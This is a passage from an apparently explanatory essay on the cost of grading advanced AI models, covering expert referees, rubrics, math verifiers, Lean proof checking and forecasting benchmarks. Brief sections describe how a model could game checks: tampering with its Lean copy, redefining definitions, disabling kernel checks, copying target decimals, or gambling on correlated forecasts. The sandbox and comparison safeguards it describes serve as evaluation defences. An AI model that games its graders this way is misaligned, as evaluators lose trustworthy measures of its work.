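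The human deliverables cost less than the grading. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $361 using median US wages, or about $79,000 for all 220 tasks. Those deliverables can be reused as the comparison for any number of models. At the same wages, 109 minutes of grading is worth $86, so grading a single model could cost up to $170,000. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what professionals this experienced charge.

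Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement. The automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time. The difference looks small partly because the experts are inconsistent themselves. If every comparison has a right verdict, ties are rare and graders err independently, these rates imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 74%. The automated grader did worse on the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own style. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

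### Refereeing proofs

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten unpublished research problems, a public message board and no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. For the second batch, they recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems. They received 39 solutions because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict on each solution.

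Solutions in the top two grades passed, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. A referee who was unsure how to classify a gap in a proof had to decide whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
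| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, counts "six to seven" problems because some solutions were borderline.

The failures show why the referees had to be specialists. AI solutions often proved the routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to a geometry problem relied on a theorem that would have settled the question at once, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem. Its answer to a problem on random processes misquoted a published result, an error the editors said a non-expert would have trouble spotting.

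Howlett reports that the organisers paid the graders. Abouzaid and colleagues call the payment "modest research funding" and don't state the amount. Two eight-hour days for 30 people come to 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. At $100 an hour, grading would cost $48,000, or about $1,230 per solution, before travel and the editors' time. Computing for all four systems cost about $9,100. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to produce and, at this rate, would cost about $12,300 to grade.

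Thirty reviewers met again on 8 and 9 October to grade a third batch from five systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and each problem was solved by at least one system. The one entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none. Wrong answers now earned negative marks, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when they had no proof. This also reduces the grading work for referees, who scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains.

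Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. Five systems could submit at most 50 solutions, so another 480 hours of refereeing costs at least $960 per solution, or $9,600 for ten. The computing cost of OpenAI's entry had fallen by more than two-thirds since June, while the reviewers' time had not become noticeably cheaper. The next batch, in January 2027, will need new problems and another round of refereeing.

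### More tasks or more graders

An evaluator with a fixed budget can have several experts grade each task or spread them over more tasks. If *k* graders mark the model's work on each of *n* tasks, the variance of its average score is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*)/*n*

Here σ_b² measures how much the quality of the model's work varies between tasks, and σ_w² measures how much graders' scores vary for the same work. Only adding tasks reduces both terms, as is also the case when a model is run repeatedly on each task.

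Extra tasks also cost money. If a task costs *c*_task to write and each grading costs *c*_grade, the budget must cover *n*(*c*_task + *k* × *c*_grade). Using this to replace *n* in the variance and then finding the *k* that makes it smallest gives

*k* = √[(*c*_task/*c*_grade) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)]

The best number of graders therefore rises with the price of a task and with the amount of disagreement. A pilot in which two experts grade the same work is enough to estimate σ_w²/σ_b², which equals (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their scores.

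If tasks cost $400 each to write, gradings cost $100 each, and graders' pass-or-fail verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives *k* = 3.1. The table shows the margins on a $63,000 budget for a model that passes about half the time, first when the evaluator has to pay for the tasks and then when someone else has already written them.

| Graders per task | New tasks | 95% margin | Existing tasks | 95% margin |
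|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | ±8.7 points | 630 | ±3.9 points |
| 2 | 105 | ±7.7 points | 315 | ±4.5 points |
| 3 | 90 | ±7.5 points | 210 | ±4.9 points |
| 5 | 70 | ±7.8 points | 126 | ±5.8 points |
| 10 | 45 | ±8.9 points | 63 | ±7.5 points |

For new tasks, two to five graders per task give almost the same precision, so a rough estimate of *r* is enough. One grader per task is best when plenty of tasks already exist. Reusing tasks has a similar effect because it spreads their cost over several models. If the evaluator expects to test ten models, each task costs $40 per model, and the best *k* falls to about 1.

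By this reasoning, GDPval used more graders per task than it needed for its average scores. For win-or-lose verdicts near 50%, 71% agreement between experts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. One comparison on each of the 220 tasks would cost about $22,000 and give a margin of ±6.6 points. Nine comparisons per task cost about $198,000 and narrow the margin to about ±4.6 points, or a little less if the model's three attempts differ in quality. Without more attempts, adding graders could not reduce the margin below about ±4.3 points. A single comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval's full set would cost about $132,000 and give a margin of ±2.7 points. Some tasks would still need a second grader to measure how often experts agree.

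First Proof can't make this trade. It has only ten problems per batch and publishes a verdict on every solution, so each verdict needs to be right. If each grader is right 82% of the time, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. Adding the third grader only when the first two disagree gives the same majority verdicts, but takes 2.3 graders per task on average instead of 3. First Proof's editors did something similar by giving the more intricate solutions three referees and the others two.

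The best *k* also depends on how graders score the answers. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about European business decisions and graded six models' answers, with two experts per answer. They scored general qualities such as reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5, and also marked a checklist of 5 to 10 points specific to each question. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.29 on the general scale and 0.52 on the checklist. If a task costs four times as much as a grading, the formula gives about three graders for the general scale and two for the checklist. Both correlations pool strong and weak models, so they probably overstate how well experts agree about any one model's answers.

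### Paying once for a rubric

Having an AI judge apply rubrics can avoid most of the recurring cost of grading. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics for Hyperscribe, a system that turns recordings of medical appointments into chart entries. At $100 an hour, that is about $92,000 in total, or about $30 per rubric. The study used only 1,646 of the rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, which raises the cost to about $56 per rubric used.

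The AI judge then scored ten notes per case for each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. If a clinician had instead read every note for five minutes, each version would have taken 686 hours and cost about $69,000. On that assumption, the savings had covered the cost of the rubrics by the second version.

A model can also write the rubrics, and OpenAI's o3 did so for about $0.02 per case. Shah and colleagues measured how similarly different rubrics ranked the same ten notes, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the first four versions, the median correlation was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's rubric and the model's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's.

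This is weaker evidence for machine-written rubrics than it appears. Median scores had risen from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes scored 100%, which left smaller differences between notes for any rubric to detect. Shah and colleagues accept that this explains part of the change and attribute the rest to better machine rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so apparently the notes changed and the rubrics did not. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study.

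The high scores also mean that experts will eventually have to replace the rubrics with harder ones, as they do with answer keys.

Two OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 use rubrics on a larger scale. In HealthBench, physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, including some that deduct points for harmful or misleading statements. PaperBench asks a model to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the papers' authors, divide each reproduction into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. An AI judge grades the 8,316 requirements at the ends of the branches, and weighted averages of those grades produce a score for each paper. This structure allows partial credit, and the judge doesn't have to assess months of research in a single verdict.

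### What a rubric leaves out

Rubrics work less well when a good answer uses an unexpected method. In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil solved the problem on random processes with a different method from the human authors' and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. A rubric based on the human authors' solution would probably have required steps that this proof didn't contain. A rubric is just as likely to miss an error, since nobody would think to write a criterion against citing a particular nonexistent theorem.

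Some qualities are also hard to put into words. Shah and colleagues' clinicians had the most trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, for who had said what, and for the patient's emotions. The researchers accepted a clinician's rubric only if the AI judge consistently scored the clinician's favorite note above their least favorite. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't test whether the rubric can separate two good notes, as evaluators of strong models need to do.

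A question-specific checklist also partly measures how closely an answer matches the thinking of the expert who wrote the checklist. Arnal and colleagues asked the experts who had written 33 questions to write ideal answers, which other experts then graded without knowing who had written them. These answers met 95% of the checklist points, compared with 55% for Claude Fable 5, the best model. The gap was much smaller on the general scale, at 4.33 against 4.04 out of 5. The question writers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had revised each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model missed enough of the points. The graders ranked the human answer first in 74% of cases, so its advantage was probably real, but the checklist is likely to exaggerate it.

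### Adding a model after the experts have left

Grading the six models took Arnal and colleagues' experts more than 4,000 hours, or nearly 700 hours per model. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models will become harder as the organisation loses access to those experts. It would have to recruit new graders, who may have different standards. Most of the original experts gave average scores between 3.5 and 4.0 on the general scale, and the two best models were only 0.23 points apart. If a new panel gave next year's model 0.2 points more than Fable 5 received, the difference could reflect a better model or a more generous panel.

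To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can keep the old answers and have the new panel regrade some of them, mixed in with the new model's. An expert needed about five hours to grade all six answers to a question, or 50 minutes per answer. With 150 questions and two graders per answer, grading would take 250 hours for the new model and another 250 for Fable 5's old answers. At $100 an hour, the evaluator would pay $50,000 instead of $25,000. 150 questions may well be enough, since about 100 were typically sufficient to separate each of the six models from the next at a strict significance level (*p* = 0.01).

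GDPval includes a version of this remedy. Its graders always compare a model's work with the same human deliverable, so a generous grader is generous to both. A new panel could still care more about formatting, for example, than the old one, and having it regrade a few old comparisons would show the difference.

If evaluators replace departed experts with an AI judge, the judge may agree with individual experts more than they agree with one another, but this doesn't make it better than an expert. In EuroExec, rankings by DeepSeek V4-Pro had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.51 with those of individual experts, while the experts' rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 to 0.43 with one another. An expert's score combines an opinion that most experts share with personal quirks, and comparing two experts brings in two sets of quirks. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.29, even a perfect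 measure of the shared opinion would have a correlation of only √0.29, or about 0.54, with one expert's scores. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.40 with an expert's would exceed the experts' 0.29 but account for only about 55% of the variation in the shared opinion.

DeepSeek also exaggerated the differences between models. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Fable 5, and DeepSeek's from 2.72 to 4.54. An evaluator who can still get grades from a few experts can use them to correct such a judge's bias.

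### What disagreement means when no single answer is right

One of EuroExec's questions asks for a board memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Two experts graded the same model-written memo. On the general scale, one gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the other 1.8. On the checklist they almost agreed, giving it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. They found nearly the same omissions but disagreed about how much they mattered.

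Adding graders helps correct mistakes, but it doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement. If one grader overlooks a wrong total in a spreadsheet, a right verdict exists, and the majority is more likely to find it when there are more graders. If two executives differ over how much risk a company should take, asking more executives only gives a better estimate of how many would choose each option.

The meaning of a win rate depends on whether experts disagree because of error or taste. If GDPval's experts disagree only because each of them errs 18% of the time, their errors pull every win rate towards 50%. A true gap of 10 points between two models then shows up as about 6.5, and detecting it takes about 2.4 times as many labels as with perfect graders. If the experts differ only in taste, a measured gap of 6.5 points is the actual difference in how often professionals prefer each model's work.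 The 71% agreement rate fits both explanations, so it can't distinguish them.

Graders' reasons can help separate disagreements caused by mistakes from those caused by preference. GDPval's experts had to justify their rankings in detail. An evaluator could show each grader the other's reasons and ask for a second verdict. A grader who had missed a calculation error would probably concede, while one who preferred a shorter report might not. But a confident grader could talk the other into a wrong verdict. First Proof limited this risk by letting referees ask one another only for mathematical clarification and telling them to make their own judgements.

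Experts seem to disagree more as models improve. GDPval's experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. When other experts reviewed deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, they rated GPT-5's better 23% of the time. Shah and colleagues' clinicians also agreed less as the notes got better. It may therefore take more expert verdicts to separate two strong models than two weak ones, even if each verdict costs the same.

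Experts can disagree about single answers and still rank the models consistently. Arnal and colleagues recalculated the results using only the ten harshest graders and then only the ten most lenient. The order of the six models barely changed, except that the harsh group could not clearly separate the top two. The share of tasks a model "solved", 57% for the best model, is less well supported than the ranking, because the experts' standards differ so much and Arnal and colleagues chose the pass mark. That mark was an average of 3 out of 5 on the general scale and 60% of the checklist.

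## Replacing the expert with a program or proof checker

When no expert can answer a question, an evaluator can sometimes still mark answers to it by writing a verifier, a program that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Mathematics has the most questions of this kind, because some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to recognise.

### Marking a problem that nobody has solved

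The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of ways to rearrange its roots without breaking any equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy. For *x*² − 2, whose roots are √2 and −√2, the group consists of swapping the roots and leaving them alone. The inverse Galois problem is the question of whether every finite group is the Galois group of some polynomial with rational coefficients.

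Mathematicians pay special attention to the 26 sporadic groups, which are basic building blocks of finite groups but belong to none of the infinite families. During the 1980s they settled all of them except the Mathieu group M23, which consists of 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² ways to rearrange 23 objects.

The prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* requires a model to produce a polynomial of degree 23 with Galois group M23 and whole-number coefficients of fewer than 100 digits, written in the syntax of the algebra program Magma. Epoch AI had no answer key when it set the problem, because nobody knew such a polynomial.

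A program can still test a candidate quickly by factoring the polynomial using only remainders after division by a prime. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors match the cycle lengths of some rearrangement in the Galois group. M23 contains only 12 of the 1,255 possible patterns of cycle lengths, so a candidate fails if one of these primes gives any other pattern. About 94% of all rearrangements of 23 objects have one of the other patterns. The Galois group of an ordinary polynomial of degree 23 contains every rearrangement, so such a polynomial usually fails at the first prime. If a candidate keeps passing, Magma can compute its group exactly.

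Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, presented a polynomial that passes, with coefficients of at most 14 digits. They searched with numerical approximations whose errors they did not control, then guessed exact values from the decimals. This doesn't weaken the result, because they checked the final polynomials exactly in Magma and another algebra program, PARI/GP.

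The check does not show who deserves the credit. Huang and colleagues used Claude and ChatGPT to write code, test hypotheses and devise computing strategies. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans because one author had said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. A month later, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

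### FrontierMath: Open Problems

The M23 problem belonged to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that Epoch AI expanded to 50 problems in July 2026. Each problem has its own verifier. One of the simpler verifiers is for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half their positions. A program can confirm a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

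Other verifiers are harder to write. Some problems ask for an algorithm that works for every whole number. No program can test every number, so the verifier tries the algorithm on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, payments to mathematicians are the benchmark's main cost, because the problems and verifiers take a lot of work. Epoch AI also reviews the code and tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, such as the Mathieu group M22 in place of M23.

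These precautions did not always work. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities (points where it isn't smooth). The other was to find an algorithm that determines whether a given knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. Epoch AI had listed the knot problem as a potential breakthrough, the highest of its four grades of significance. The most important results may often be hard for a program to verify, because they tend to be general and a program can test only particular cases.

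A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that very likely at least 10% of the 50 problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the verifier could accept. The estimate combines very rough guesses about individual problems, which vary widely. The guess for M23 is a 95–99% chance of a solution.

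A failed attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model solves none of ten problems, several of them may have been impossible. Epoch AI doesn't give models percentage scores on this benchmark, mainly because it retires each problem once somebody solves it, since a later model could look up the published solution.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution, which was to a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then also solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it wasn't notable enough. In August, an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, and Epoch AI provisionally counts this as an AI solution. The benchmark also includes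 a problem on elliptic curves of large rank, where rank measures how rich an equation's rational solutions are. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the mathematicians' record for such curves within days.

### Numerical matches

HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, relies more openly on numerical evidence. Some of its problems ask for a closed form, meaning an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only compute as a decimal. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches the known decimal to high precision.

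Such a match is strong evidence. If a model tried a billion formulas against a 30-digit number and the digits behaved randomly, the chance of any accidental match would be about 1 in 10²¹. But near misses in mathematics are not always random. The number *e*^(π√163) lies within a trillionth of a whole number without being one, for reasons number theorists understand. HorizonMath therefore treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

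A model could also cheat by copying the decimal into its answer or by submitting a numerical procedure instead of a formula. HorizonMath uses an AI judge to reject such answers, so its labels partly depend on the kind of fallible grading that a verifier is meant to replace.

### How a proof checker marks a submission

Most open problems in mathematics ask for the proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. A proof checker can mark the proof if it is formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a program called the kernel checks each logical step.

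FrontierMath Erdős, also from Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair item. The only impossible items would be conjectures that nobody can prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

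Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 have this property, so for *n* = 4 the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 give *N* = 8. Erdős conjectured that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

A model writes its proof on a machine without network access. It could tamper with its own copy of Lean or of the conjecture, but only the text of the proof leaves the machine. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then compiles the submission and a trusted copy of the conjecture separately. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, so Comparator compiles them in a sandbox that restricts what the code can change.

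Comparator next checks that the submitted theorem and every definition behind it are identical to the trusted ones. Otherwise, a model could redefine "sum" and make Problem 1 trivial. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the conjecture as a new axiom or using "sorry", a placeholder for a gap in a proof. Finally, Comparator replays the entire proof through the kernel, because a submission can switch off the kernel's checks during ordinary compilation.

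Adamczewski and Bloom say an evaluator must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The kernel's record is good but not perfect. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a false theorem pass. Epoch AI assumes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean has other bugs, but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be extremely rare and fairly easy to spot.

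### Results on the Erdős problems

In the first official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra disproved Problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218, and proved Problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. It also disproved Problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this because it cost $405, which was over budget. The overspend happened because they didn't yet know Astra's prices.

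A lead of two problems to none is weak evidence by itself. If two models were equally good and exactly one of them solved each problem, the same model would solve both half the time. Repeated attempts make it less likely that Astra succeeded by luck. Counting the official run, it resolved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four.

Larger budgets produced more solutions, but at a higher average cost. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the official run. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

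No mathematician had to read a proof to produce these scores, so gold labels are not the binding constraint on this benchmark. To learn more about Astra, an evaluator would have to pay for more computing or find more problems. In First Proof, by contrast, referees have to read the proofs from every new system.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count includes solutions from outside Epoch AI, many of them in OpenAI's October release, so it is not a model's score. Once a model's training data could contain those solutions, a fair comparison has to leave out the 17 solved problems. The other 51 are probably harder on average, because more attempts to solve them have failed.

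The scores may also understate what models can do. An OpenAI model's proof resolving Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model with a correct argument could easily spend its $300 before it finished translating such a proof into Lean. Epoch AI chose custom verifiers for its Open Problems benchmark partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalisation.

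### What people still have to do

Someone has to choose the problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website erdosproblems.com, picked these 68 from 652 open ones and calls the selection very personal. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum. One new idea about Sidon sets might settle several of the seven, though Bloom would be surprised if it settled them all. The seven may therefore provide less information than seven unrelated problems would, as with test questions that share a reading passage.

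Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. Epoch AI warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

Lean's conventions make such errors easy. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement "*n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n*" therefore fails in Lean when *n* = 0. A conjecture with a similar slip could be easy to disprove for a reason unrelated to the mathematics.

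Ordinary ambiguity also causes trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI search through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which resolved nine statements from seven problems but clearly settled only four of those problems. For Problem 741, the result depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. A proof checker can certify both results, but a person has to decide which question Erdős was asking.

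Judging significance takes still more expert time. Bloom had to recast Astra's disproof of Problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) to find a natural way of understanding it. For Problem 74, the formal theorem shows only that a function with a certain property exists. The argument behind it seems to identify such a function, which is a more informative result, but the checker did not certify it. Mathematicians also have to work out whether a proof contains a new idea or repackages old ones.

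### Reading 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000.

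OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

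About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which may leave a reader far less to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library. A specialist can read those nine lines and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

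A paper's Lean code may not cover its main result. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from Xena about 290 of the theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Xena pointed out in November that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

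The remaining 400 or so manuscripts need human referees. Refereeing took about 12 hours per solution in First Proof's second batch. At that pace, refereeing all 400 would take 4,800 hours and cost $480,000 at $100 an hour. The true figure is probably higher, because First Proof chooses problems with short proofs. Even at $1,200 each, refereeing a manuscript would cost more than the top of the range that Leech and colleagues give for producing one.

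Finding qualified readers may be a bigger difficulty than money, since some papers have only a few. The papers also depend on one another. A 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, so a referee has to check all three to verify the whole argument.

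### Which fields have such checks

Custom verifiers suit problems that ask for a definite object or algorithm. Epoch AI says that this tilts its Open Problems towards combinatorics and number theory, with some discrete questions from other areas, such as knot theory. Lean covers more of mathematics because it needs only a formal statement, but that statement may require definitions that Lean's library doesn't contain. Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent is software, where automatic tests can grade a program, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that those tests can reject working fixes.

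Lean can check a growing body of mathematics. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last remaining theorem on a well-known list of 100 to formalise. But building a useful library takes more than producing proofs quickly. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort and warns that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

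No comparable program can mark a legal memo, a treatment plan or advice to a company's board. In mathematics, a formal check can mark a proof of a stated theorem, but it can't determine whether a question is worth asking or whether an intermediate statement is the right one to prove. Finding such questions and statements is much of a mathematician's work, and a model that resolved all 68 Erdős conjectures might still be poor at both.

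Models should also do unusually well on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers can train a model by rewarding every answer the program accepts, and the model can use the same program to discard its own failed attempts. If a model finds a correct solution once in 100 independent tries, then with a reliable verifier and 300 tries it has a 95% chance of producing a solution that passes. If the same model wrote a sound legal memo once in 100 tries, a lawyer would have to read 100 memos on average to find one.

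## Waiting for real outcomes to supply the answer

Outside mathematics and software, evaluators can sometimes get a label by waiting. They can use a resolving question, which is a question about the future whose answer becomes known on a stated date. In early 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file its first registration papers for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Answering well in January took some knowledge of the company and of financial markets, but anyone who could look up whether OpenAI had filed could mark the answers later.

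### Scoring a probability

Forecasters answer such questions with a probability, *f*. The Brier score for one question is (*f* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Ana gives an event an 80% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it happens, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben 0.16. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36.

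When the true chance is *p*, a forecaster's expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is bad luck that no forecaster can avoid. The second is zero only if the forecaster states the true chance, so the best strategy is to report an honest estimate. If the true chance is 80%, Ana's expected score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.20. Ben still beats Ana on one such question in five, but over several hundred questions, Ana will almost certainly have the better average.

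This works even if nobody knows that 80% was right. An expert who thought the probability was 60% and graded the two forecasts in advance would have preferred Ben's. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it can be used to rank two forecasters correctly even if both are better than every human.

Evaluators often report calibration too. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events given a 10% chance actually happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to explain why calibration is not enough. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who is more likely to win. Suppose another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but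 more useful, and has a better (lower) total Brier score over the 100 questions, 0.85 against 0.99.

Outcome labels contain some errors. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or disputed ways, and that an AI search tool resolved 1–5% of questions wrongly. If 3% of a test's questions resolve wrongly, a forecaster who knew every true answer would get the best expected score by claiming to be 97% sure of each one.

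### The price in questions

The noise in a comparison of two forecasters depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question. For Ana and Ben, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.16. At a slightly lower standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a mean gap of 0.01 with 80% power (a multiplier of 2.80) takes 2.80² × 0.15²/0.01², or about 1,760 independent questions.

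Real questions are rarely independent. The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to questions about student loans, tariffs and much else, so a forecaster who misjudged the election probably did badly on many of them. The formula for grouped test items applies here too. If questions come in groups of 20 with a shared cause, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average difference is 2.9 times what it would be if the questions were independent.

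| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 440 | 1,280 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 | 5,120 |
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 20,500 |

Forecasters can also gain from gambling when many events share a cause. Suppose an election is a coin toss, and each of 100 events has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and 10% if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win gives every event 90%, and scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if the other does. The gambler does much worse on average but finishes far ahead half the time. If enough forecasters gamble on each candidate, one of them will top the leaderboard whoever wins the election.

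Adding more questions about the same election doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts in each, so that a lucky guess about one event counts only once. They doubt that current models gamble this way deliberately, because the models' forecasts aren't consistent enough. But an overconfident model could get the same benefit by accident.

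### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up entirely of questions with no known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. The original set had 1,000 regularly updated questions, and each round now has 500. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as stock prices and counts of armed conflicts. The rest are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The leaderboard converts Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

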